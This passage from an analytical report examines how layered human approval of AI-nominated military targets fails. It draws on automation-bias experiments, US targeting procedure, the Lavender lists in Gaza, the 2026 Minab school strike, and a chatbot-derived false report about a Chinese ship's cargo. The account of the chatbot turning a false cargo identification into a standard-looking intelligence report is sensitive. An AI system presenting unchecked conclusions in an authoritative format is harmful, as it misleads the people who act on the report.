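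The experiment was very small, with six teams reported, although the paper's statistics imply seven. The tests also treat every puzzle as a separate result, even when the same team solved more than one. Still, two differences from Chiang's study might explain why the results differ. Each student answered privately before seeing the chatbot's advice, so the team had several opinions that the chatbot had not influenced. Also, a student who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, but people discussing in a chatroom whether a stranger will commit another crime cannot prove their predictions to each other.

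In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), question-answering teams could consult two AIs. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams that had started with the right one abandoned it just over 10 percent of the time. The 68 percent for Chiang's groups is not directly comparable, because it counts every case in which a group ended up with the program's wrong answer, including those the group would have got wrong anyway.

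Agreement between the AIs also made good advice more persuasive. Teams switched to a correct answer 82 percent of the time when both AIs gave it, compared with 68 percent on average. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that people were more likely to conform when AI advisers agreed. On two tasks, people were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five advisers brought no further improvement. Agreement between two AIs is stronger evidence than one AI's answer only if the two don't tend to make the same mistakes, and users can seldom tell whether they do.

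Evidence from real workplaces is more limited. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, suggests teamwork as a possible reason an algorithm helped, but it could not compare teams with people working alone.

### Conditions for a useful second review

Second reviewers added most when they could do the job well without the machine. Skilled tiebreakers improved weak first judges' results by 17 points, while people who could barely tell real hotel reviews from fake ones added little, however independent they were.

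It also helped when reviewers formed an opinion before hearing anyone else's, as the students did with their puzzles and nurses almost never did with their drugs. This was not essential, since the Spanish examiners knew the FBI's answer and still rejected it, and the Swedish radiologists could see the AI's marks.

Disagreement also has to lead to further review. In the tiebreaker design, it automatically brings in someone new. At the FBI, a verifier who disagreed would have sent the matter to a supervisor, which implied that a colleague had made a mistake. When the Spanish police disagreed with the FBI laboratory, the laboratory repeated its conclusion. The Inspector General thought it should have found out why the police disagreed and given the prints to an examiner who had not yet taken a position.

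Even then, some errors will survive because the available evidence misleads capable people as well as the machine. More examiners looking at the same prints might have called the match inconclusive and kept Mayfield out of jail, but they could not have identified Daoud without his prints.

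## Do the crew findings carry over to the approval of machine-nominated targets?

The crew findings probably carry over in part, but no published experiment appears to have tested this by comparing one approver with several on machine-identified targets. The closest studies tested people who decided alone. Unlike two pilots, who watch the same instruments for the same faults, the officials who approve a strike mostly answer different questions. A target can therefore collect several signatures even though only one group has checked what it is.

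### The steps of a planned strike

US forces call a strike that they plan in advance "deliberate". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the whole sequence, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) gives detailed rules for the early steps. In simplified form, the sequence looks like this:

| Step | Who acts | Main question | What they look at | Do they reopen the identification? |
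|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target development | Intelligence analysts | What is this, and what does it do for the enemy? | Intelligence reports and imagery | They make it |
| Quality review | Reviewers in the same command | Is the folder complete? | The target folder | Seldom |
| Vetting (optional) | Intelligence agencies | Is the description accurate? | The folder and their own intelligence | Yes |
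| Validation and legal review | A senior officer, advised by a lawyer | Is the attack useful and lawful? | The folder and any vetting votes | Usually not |
| Collateral damage estimate | Certified specialists | What else would the strike harm? | Weapon effects and the surroundings | Usually not |
| Commander's approval | The joint force commander | Which targets come first? | Summaries | Usually not |
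| Last check | The unit that will strike | Is the target still valid, and in the right place? | Current sensor data, if any | Sometimes |

The last column is an interpretation of the question that each step has to answer. Anyone in the chain can ask for more evidence.

A target proposed by software would enter this sequence as a nomination from the unit that put it forward. Analysts then build an electronic folder on the person, place or object. Reviewers in the same command check the folder against a written standard and send it back with comments if it falls short.

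Vetting is the step that tests the identification. Four agencies normally take part: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes imagery. They vote on nine elements of the folder, including the target's location, its function and the sources behind the description. Each agency compares the folder with the intelligence it produces, so a specialist in intercepted calls may catch a mistake that no satellite image reveals. An agency with no relevant intelligence must abstain. The agencies enter their votes in a shared database, and the rules do not require them to vote before seeing each other's votes.

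Commanders can skip vetting. In a 2016 manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed this but advised against it, warning that it could significantly increase the risk to an operation. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) drew attention to another warning in the manual, that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions". Two years later, the Joint Chiefs described vetting as optional and recommended it for targets that the commander thinks are easy to mischaracterize or may have both civilian and military uses, because vetting everything would overload the agencies. That is a reasonable way to ration experts' time, but a commander is least likely to request vetting when an identification looks certain, and some of those identifications will be wrong.

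At validation, a lawyer makes a recommendation, and a senior officer then decides whether attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when US forces may fire. The target's identity matters because forces may deliberately attack only military objectives, but a lawyer whose file describes a building as a barracks will generally reason from that description. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, notes that a legal review based on outdated intelligence would not have exposed the error.

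A wrong identification can also distort the collateral damage estimate. If the folder describes a school as a barracks, the specialists will not count the people inside as civilians, and their estimate will be too low. Only targets whose expected collateral damage exceeds a set limit go up to the secretary of defense or the president. The mistake could therefore keep the strike from reaching the most senior reviewers, much as the fingerprint examiner in the Mayfield case did not need a supervisor's review because he had mistakenly counted extra points.

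The commander then approves, rejects or changes a ranked list of targets. By this point, the staff have condensed each folder into a short brief, and they normally give the commander a summary of the overall plan. A summary is necessary when there are many targets, but it may leave out the one weak source an identification depends on. The intelligence agencies should get another chance to raise concerns before the decision, especially if much time has passed since validation.

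Finally, the unit that will carry out the strike confirms that the target is still valid and accurately located. The force must cancel the strike if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful. How much this check can reveal depends on what the unit can see. A pilot overhead may notice a playground, while a ship's crew launching a missile at distant coordinates has to rely on what others report.

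### How many signatures check the identity?

Approved targets carry the same signatures whether the vetting was strong or weak. Suppose that analysts send forward 100 false identifications, and that each of four agencies with relevant intelligence would independently object to 40 of them. If all four vote, about 13 pass without an objection. If two abstain, 36 pass, and if three abstain, 60 pass. If the commander skips vetting, all 100 go on to the lawyer.

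An agency's objection during vetting does not block a strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that vetting clarifies the risk and uncertainty for the commander, who remains free to attack, and that it is not meant to "reduce or share in the risk of a strike". In principle, this guards against social loafing because the commander cannot pass responsibility to the agencies, but four votes in favor may still reassure the commander.

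The agencies' capacity is limited too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow ten working days for a routine vetting request, or 48 hours for an urgent one, and recommend about 20 targets per session, so a list of 1,000 nominations would need about 50 sessions. Software can produce such a list far faster than the agencies can vet it, so a command that relies heavily on software will have to add experts, wait longer or vet a smaller share of its targets.

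### A strike on a moving target

For targets that may soon disappear, such as a missile launcher on a truck, US forces use a faster sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Someone still has to check the law, the rules of engagement and the likely collateral damage, but several steps can happen at once. If an aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, its crew may find and identify a target at almost the same time, then follow what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process". The Joint Chiefs also advise giving authority over the most urgent strikes to the command post with the best information, which may be a junior one.

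Fewer people review a fast strike than a planned one, but they have fresher evidence. In a planned strike, a label that was right years ago can pass from file to file. In a fast strike, people identify the target by observing it, and if they lose track of it, they will probably have to locate it again. However, they may get only a brief look and have no time to consult another source.

The 1994 shootdown of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq shows how a second observer can fail in those conditions, although no AI was involved. Two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone picked up the helicopters on radar. The fighters' electronic identification equipment did not get the reply expected from a friendly aircraft. The lead pilot flew past the helicopters for a closer look, decided they were Soviet-made Hinds of the kind Iraq used, and asked his wingman to confirm.

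The wingman made his own pass and replied "Tally two". The lead pilot took this as confirmation, and the fighters shot down both helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The wingman later told investigators he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. He was a lieutenant colonel and outranked the lead pilot, a captain, so fear of contradicting a superior does not explain why he didn't object.

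Two trained pilots looked at the target, but the second had heard the first's answer before he looked, and he never gave an identification of his own. A signature on a planned strike can be just as ambiguous. A lawyer who signs may mean "this would be lawful if the description is right", while the commander takes the signature to mean "the lawyer has confirmed that this is a barracks". The vetting votes are clearer, because an agency that votes to agree is agreeing with the description, and one that can't judge has to record that.

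### Experiments on identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this kind of task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy. They then usually received advice from a teammate, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and participants could keep or change their answers.

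Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. Some of those changes corrected mistakes, so the figure measures how readily they followed advice, not automation bias alone. Many participants also had little reason to trust their own judgment. In practice rounds without time pressure, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, and guessing would have averaged 2.5.

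People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20 percent chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice. The chance peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to the overconfidence of beginners. The later fall is less certain because few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

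The results for human advisers may matter more for a sign-off chain, because later approvers usually hear from a colleague who has already accepted the machine's proposal. Participants who had identified all five practice aircraft correctly changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after advice from a well-tested AI, but about 24 percent after advice from a well-tested human analyst. If officers behave the same way, an analyst's endorsement could make a machine's mistake more persuasive to the next approver.

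The nearest evidence from military personnel comes from cadets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey:

| | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
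| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, estimated share of trials where the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

By either measure, the cadets made this error less than half as often. Their training may be the reason, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the experiment can't show this because the two groups differed in other ways. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, and they came from one academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets were also better at the task, although the difference in errors remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

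Cadets were more willing to change their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues regard the greater trust in a tested adviser as well calibrated. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but in this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. In a sign-off chain, all the approvers would probably have heard the same assurance about the software, so it could make them all less vigilant at once.

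The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of trials, about the same as the public. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust. Kahn and colleagues say the analysis covers trials where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each saw five easier pictures, with AI advice on four-ninths of them, which would give about 524 trials with advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to cover nearly all of them, even those where the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected the AI.

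Wrongly rejecting a machine's output can still be disastrous. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

These experiments may understate automation bias in real approvals for two reasons. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an analyst who receives a machine-nominated target sees the machine's answer first. The AI was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Analysts might therefore be more likely to accept a wrong nomination from a targeting system that is usually right.

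Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, studied decisions closer to those in a strike, such as redirecting missiles in flight to new targets. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), she argued that people tend not to look for contrary evidence once they have accepted a computer's solution, and that short deadlines can make this worse. Her missile task concerned how to reach a target, so it does not show how well people judge whether the target is genuine.

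### From the cockpit to the strike cell

A strike cell, the group that prepares and approves strikes, differs from a cockpit in several ways that could make a second person less useful. For example, its members act in sequence, so later members know that someone has already said yes. Second checkers made less effort in a Berlin experiment but not in Bertović's study of trainee inspectors, and neither study involved targeting.

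The effect of rank is harder to predict. In a cockpit, the person who needs to object is often the junior one. In a planned strike, target files mostly move up the ranks, and a general can reject an analyst's work without much awkwardness. Objecting is harder at the end, when a crew with doubts has to question an order that a general has approved. No experiment has tested either situation in targeting.

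The effect of time pressure is better supported, since pilots made more wrong diagnoses under it in the 2007 experiment that Mosier describes. That finding applies most clearly to fast strikes, because a planned strike can take days.

Software can bring some of that pressure into planned strikes by increasing the number of files. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System to help identify targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison concerns speed and staffing, so it does not show that accuracy suffered. But with so few people, each must handle more targets or leave more of the checking to the software.

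Approvers also get less feedback than pilots. A crew that shuts down the working engine by mistake will soon find out. After a strike, US forces assess whether the weapon hit, what damage it did and whether to attack again, and a strike on a wrongly identified building can look like a success by those measures. They also assess collateral damage, which may reveal the error, but only if someone can find out who was inside. Approvers who seldom learn of their mistakes will plausibly come to trust the process too much, though this is an inference.

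Other differences should help. Specialized roles are the most promising, since an imagery analyst and a signals analyst are less likely to share a blind spot than two pilots reading one display. But each specialist may be the only person checking a particular fact, and colleagues who don't know this may assume someone else has checked it.

The evidence that training helps is stronger for individuals than for groups. Training reduced commission errors among Skitka's students but did not measurably reduce their omission errors. It may also explain why the cadets did better than the public. Neither study shows that trained people check one another more effectively.

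Unlike Skitka's students, approvers have a legal duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. According to Just Security, targeting officers, lawyers and the commander all share this responsibility. Sharing it could encourage each to rely on the others. But US military law can punish an individual for negligently failing to perform a known duty, without proof that they meant to hit civilians. The Berlin experiments on individual feedback suggest that the threat of punishment would work best if approvers expected someone to examine the checks each of them made.

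The stakes are also much higher than in a laboratory, which should reduce loafing. It is less clear that loafing would be lower than in a real cockpit, because pilots are aboard the plane they could crash, while the people who approve a strike are usually far from the people it could kill.

### The case for layered approval

Officers who defend layered approval can argue that the crew experiments test the wrong thing, because most of the layers were never meant to identify the target a second time. The lawyer is there to stop unlawful attacks, the damage specialists to limit harm to people nearby, and the commander to decide whether the strike is worth the risk. Judging these layers by how many misidentifications they catch would ignore their main jobs.

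They can also point to safeguards against misidentifying a target. Where vetting takes place, agencies with separate sources examine the target's description, and an agency that disagrees must explain why. If an agency doesn't reply, the staff must tell the officer who validates the target and must not record the silence as an abstention. Planners also have a no-strike list of protected places, such as schools and hospitals, that can expose a mistake in the target folder. Each command limits how old the intelligence behind a target may be. Once the intelligence passes that limit, the target comes off the target list and should go through vetting and validation again.

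Finally, successful checks leave little public trace, so outsiders mainly hear about the failures. When an agency's objection stops a strike on a farmhouse, for example, journalists have no damage to photograph.

This is a strong argument for keeping the layers, and nothing in the cockpit or laboratory experiments contradicts it. Removing the lawyer because lawyers rarely catch misidentified buildings would let through other unlawful strikes. But the argument does not justify counting every signature as another check of the target's identity. The safeguards against misidentification work only if the command uses them and keeps its information current. A no-strike list cannot protect a school that nobody has added to it, and an age limit does little if an analyst renews an old entry without looking at a new image.

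The armed forces could support their case with figures. Under the 2016 rules, staff must record vetting votes in the target database, along with the reason for removing any target from a list. The armed forces could use those records to count how often an agency objected to an identification, and how often the commander approved the strike anyway.

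## What happened to layered approval in recent wars?

In three recent cases, an error got past several people who could have stopped it. Israeli officers reportedly took about 20 seconds to approve each person the Lavender software had marked for assassination in Gaza. In Minab, Iran, US forces struck a primary school that a military database still listed as part of a naval base. In the spring of 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot, but this error, unlike the other two, was discovered in time.

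Each failure could have happened because the reviewers made too little effort, because they all relied on the same bad data, or because nobody carried out a step that would have exposed the error. News reports can sometimes establish that people skipped a step, but they rarely show how carefully anyone checked. None of these cases measures social loafing, because nobody knows how carefully the same people would have checked if they alone had been responsible.

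### Lavender's lists in Gaza

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to a journalist. According to *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an article for the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, the software rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. In the early weeks of the war that began in October 2023, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

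According to the officers, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged about 90 percent of them correct. It then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without finding out why the software had chosen someone or examining the raw intelligence. In a passage excerpted by Longreads (2024), one officer said that humans often acted as a "rubber stamp". The officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man.

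That check could only catch women listed by mistake, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. It would miss the men who, according to the officers, Lavender had marked because they shared a name with a fighter or used a phone that had once belonged to one.

The sample did not protect these men either. If the army checked 400 names and found 10 percent of them wrong, the true rate was probably between 7 and 13 percent. Across 37,000 people, that would mean roughly 2,600 to 4,800 wrongly marked. Checking a sample can show about how many names are wrong, but somebody has to examine each file to find out which ones. The rate also applied only to the list as it stood when the army drew the sample. One officer told Abraham that the numbers changed constantly, depending on where the army set the bar for counting someone as a Hamas operative. A lower bar would probably have led to more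 people being wrongly marked.

The Conversation describes another system used in the attacks, Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when people marked by Lavender returned home, often to their families. Officers told Abraham that they sometimes bombed a house without confirming that the man was still inside, so the last check before a strike could fail even when he had been correctly identified.

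The Israeli military disputed much of this in a statement that the Guardian published on the same day as Abraham's article. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was a terrorist. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces could attack. It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

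The two accounts point to different failures. If the officers are right that the army dropped the requirement to look at the raw intelligence, the army skipped a step by policy. If the requirement remained in force, officers who approved people as targets in 20 seconds made far too little effort or had far too little time. Bad data contributed in both versions, since a phone with a new owner would cause errors in the software's output and mislead anyone who trusted its records.

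The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reported in December 2024 that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers approve strikes expected to kill as many as 20 civilians. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed. This supports the officers' claim that the army had loosened its approval process, but not the 10 percent error rate or the 20 seconds. Both figures still depend on the officers' word, because the military does not appear to have published the sample or any audit of the approvals.

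### How the school in Minab stayed on the target list

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during classes. Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The local prosecutor's final count, which is later and more detailed, is 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and three others, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

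By mid-October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff that the Pentagon would not publish its findings before the November 3 elections, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Crust News. The Pentagon does not appear to have published them since. This account therefore relies heavily on anonymous officials, and some of it may be wrong.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still described the building as military, which had once been correct. The New York Times (2026) reported that the site originally belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. A fence separating the site from the base went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images show that watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. The agency had paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than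 to Iran's navy.

One analyst did notice that the site no longer fitted its old description. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, says that the analyst flagged the changes in 2019 in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. The warning never reached the commanders. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to the target database either, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates.

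Reviewers then checked the building several times without correcting the entry. The images used for the strike were reportedly seven years old, so the reviewers may have lacked recent pictures. But if that figure is right, the images would date from about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up and around the time the analyst noticed the changes, so their age can't be the whole explanation. A fence doesn't prove that a building is a school, but it should have prompted someone to ask whether the building still belonged to the base. Crust News reports that a UN fact-finding mission later called the school "clearly identifiable", though the State Department did not consider the mission's report credible.

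By February, the outdated entry had reached Central Command, the US headquarters running the war, where officers used it to create the coordinates. According to the Times, they were responsible for checking what the intelligence agencies sent them. Intelligence officers were expected to update old entries with data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, but that sometimes doesn't happen in the first days of a war.

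The Times compares the strike with the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site and relied on that failed check, years before language models could have contributed to such an error.

It is also unclear whether anyone in 2026 considered the school as a separate target. One person told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it for attack. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area, but not whether US forces had confused it with the school. If the building had its own target folder, several people should have asked what it was, but planners may never have asked about individual buildings if they treated the whole compound as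 a single base.

Vetting by agencies with their own intelligence might have exposed the mistake, but it is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Nobody has publicly established whether Central Command requested vetting for Minab.

According to Cohen, senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date, and approved strikes that included the one on the school. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), drawing on an earlier CNN report, adds that the warnings appeared inside the platform used to develop targets and that analysts could not update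 everything before the strikes began.

Those alerts were about the age of the intelligence and did not identify the building as a school. If hundreds of Iranian targets carried the same alert, it would not have made this one stand out. But the alert did mean that commanders needed to check again before firing.

Reviewers may have had one more chance to catch the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a review that normally takes place 24 to 48 hours before a planned strike. Reviewers who notice anything odd can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images of the site. Nobody has reported whether they asked in this case. Without newer images or some other reason for doubt, they would have seen a military target that had long been on the list.

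The table gives one interpretation of how the three explanations apply to each layer:

| Layer | Too little effort? | Shared bad data? | Step skipped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's 2019 note | No sign of it | No | Yes, the note never reached the target database |
| Later reviews of the site | Possible | Likely | No |
| Central Command's check of the entry | Unknown | Likely | Possible |
| Vetting by other agencies | Unknown | Less likely, as they have their own sources | Unknown |
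| Re-verification of old intelligence | Not the main problem | Not the main problem | Yes, according to CNN's sources |
| Review shortly before the strike | Possible | Likely | Possible |

The skipped re-verification is the best-supported explanation, because several people described it to CNN and the step was meant to catch this kind of error. Shared data helps explain why the remaining layers did not make up for the skipped step.

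### Was AI to blame for Minab?

The Pentagon's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes. Officials and journalists have given different answers about whether it or any other AI contributed to the strike. The main accounts are:

| Account | What went wrong | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, March | Probably human error, and unlikely to be new technology | Officials familiar with the preliminary inquiry |
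| Albergotti, March | Human analysts missed changes in images and public information about the school | Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign |
| Bloomberg, October, relayed by Crust News | Flawed intelligence, old images and overreliance on AI | An account of the Pentagon's unpublished report |

These accounts can both be true. Albergotti's sources contend that people wrote the original entry and failed to update it. Officers could still have relied too much on AI later, for example by assuming that software which combined so many sources would have flagged a school. Maven could then have worked as designed and still led people to check less. It is impossible to tell whether this happened until the Pentagon publishes its report and explains what it means by overreliance.

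A machine may not have nominated the school as a target. Albergotti's sources thought the compound probably came from a list that US forces had built up over decades. The Decoder says that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but the Times reports that Claude does not create targets directly and helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. If the entry came straight from the old list, officers who accepted it were trusting earlier analysts more than a machine, and the strike would be a poor example of automation bias.

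AI could also have contributed by speeding up planning. Albergotti writes that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. One person who reviewed 1,000 targets in a day without a break would have 86 seconds for each. The time spent on the school can't be inferred from that figure, because many people worked in parallel and much of the list was years old. But it does show how quickly a command can plan more strikes than its analysts can verify. CNN's sources say commanders bypassed the warnings out of haste.

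Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. He has a point, since a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. But finding a school in a public listing is much easier than recognizing one from above. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The software has probably improved since then. The figures also cover objects in general, so they don't show how well Maven could have told a school from a barracks.

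*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups the Minab strike with two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan. In 2015 US forces hit a medical facility and killed at least 42 people, and in 2021 they killed ten civilians after misidentifying them. The United States described both as tragic accidents. Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise rejects the idea that Minab was a "blameless mistake", because forces must take every feasible precaution even when they don't mean to hit civilians. On this view, arguing about the software distracts from the people who were responsible for checking. But a command can be responsible for a strike and also have a problem with how its officers use AI, and the two need separate fixes.

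### What changed after the strike

By September 2026, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says that the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information about civilian activity and tightened how it reviews and updates planned targets before authorizing a strike.

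The public information is probably the most useful addition for a case like Minab. The school appeared in ordinary listings that were independent of the military database, so comparing the two had a good chance of exposing the error. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing the database with services such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch. This would help less when a building has no public listing or has changed hands since it was listed.

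More alerts may not help much on their own. The old platform already had alerts for out-of-date intelligence, and commanders reportedly went ahead despite them. The stricter procedures for refreshing targets could address this, but only if a commander in a hurry can't bypass them too. It is unclear from the accounts of the changes who may override a new alert, or whether anyone records the reason.

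Maven also cannot correct the authoritative databases on its own. If it detects that a building has become a school, a person must still update the official entry, or the old label may be used in another strike. The same weakness existed in 2019, when an analyst's correct observation stayed in a separate tool. The target database's replacement is meant to automate more of this work, but it is years behind schedule.

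Commanders also had less chance than usual to learn from the mistake. The Defense Intelligence Agency usually does a full review of the satellite images and other intelligence after a notable strike, but Cohen reported that nobody had ordered one for Minab as of early July. Investigators had interviewed people involved in the strike, but Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned, while other commanders were still attacking targets in Iran. A US official told CNN that the incident needed an investigation by someone outside Central Command and the agencies involved, and that the usual review could not take place at the same time. One of Cohen's sources disagreed and said that both could have gone ahead together.

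### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and US forces made plans to intercept the ship. An analyst had misidentified the cargo, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026).

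*“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), from a small newsletter, summarizes CNN's account more fully. In its telling, the analyst works for US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii and asks a chatbot about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combines public shipping data with classified intercepts and concludes that the cargo is nuclear. The analyst then uses AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report. Armed troops were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials called off the operation.

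The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. An officer who receives a report in the usual format tends to assume that an analyst has weighed the evidence and that someone has reviewed the result. Here, software could produce the format even if neither had happened. Someone shown the chatbot's original answer would have had more reason to be suspicious.

Shared bad data best explains how the error spread. Planners, boarding troops and aircrews could all have done their jobs well and still acted on the same false sentence. Too little effort probably explains how it started, since the analyst seems to have accepted the chatbot's conclusion without carefully checking it against the underlying records. If those records contradicted the chatbot, this was a commission error and a clearer example of automation bias than Minab. It is harder to judge whether a step was skipped,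 because the public accounts do not establish whether a supervisor was supposed to approve the report before it went out.

According to the newsletter, someone checked the evidence behind the report and found that the identification of the cargo was false. Another approving officer who read only the finished report would probably have missed this, since the report looked sound.

It is unclear from the accounts who made this check or why. It could have been a routine review before any boarding, in which case the last layer worked, though very late. Or one person may have become suspicious and checked, in which case the next false report might get through. It also helped that the operation was a boarding, which takes time to prepare and which officials can call off while the aircraft are on their way, so whoever checked still had time to stop it.

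## What would make a second reviewer of a target effective?

A second reviewer is most likely to catch a false target if they assess it using separate evidence before seeing the machine's answer, and if their disagreement pauses the strike. Experiments and experience in other professions partly support these conditions, but no published study appears to have measured their effect on real strikes. After a mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021, the US military began to build several such checks. It cut most of the staff doing this work in 2025 without measuring whether the checks worked.

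### Identifying the target before seeing the machine's answer

An analyst who opens a file labeled "barracks" will tend to look for signs of a barracks. A command could instead give the analyst the images and intercepted messages without the software's label and ask for a written identification. The analyst would see the software's answer only afterwards, and any disagreement would go to someone who had seen neither answer.

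Results from the puzzle-solving students and the tiebreaker study both suggest that answering first helps, except in cases that mislead both people and machines. The main drawback is the extra labor. If analysts and software disagreed as often as people and AI did in the tiebreaker study, between 220 and 490 of every 1,000 nominations would go to another person.

Even with the label hidden, an analyst who receives only the software's nominations can infer that it flagged every one. The command could mix in files on ordinary buildings that the software had not nominated. With equal numbers of each, the analyst could infer very little from receiving a file, but would have twice as many to read.

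### Using separate sources

A reviewer with a different source can catch errors that aren't visible in the original file, such as an outdated label. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) provided for this by ordering the major commands to set up teams to study the civilians, buildings and services around possible targets, using public information, aid groups and foreign governments as well as intelligence. Nine commands would start with two people each and probably need four in the long run, such as an intelligence analyst, a specialist in the local population, a civil engineer and an urban planner. The plan also told intelligence officials to add information about civilians to the main target databases.

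The Pentagon's inspector general found that this part of the plan had produced new policies but few usable results, and that the commands still lacked intelligence products that incorporated the new knowledge of civilian life (Department of Defense OIG, 2026).

Former staff told ProPublica (*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, 2026) that, under the plan, they would have started mapping civilian life in Iran months before the war and updated the no-strike list. That work could have identified the school in Minab, which maps had marked as a school since at least 2013. But some of the former staff lost their jobs in the cuts, and nobody can test what they would have found.

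Checking a second source doesn't provide independent confirmation if both sources have the same origin. If one database copied its label from another, a reviewer who consults both has seen one piece of evidence twice. To avoid this, the reviewer has to trace each label to the original observation and check its date, which takes time and access to the underlying intelligence.

### Making one person answer for the identification

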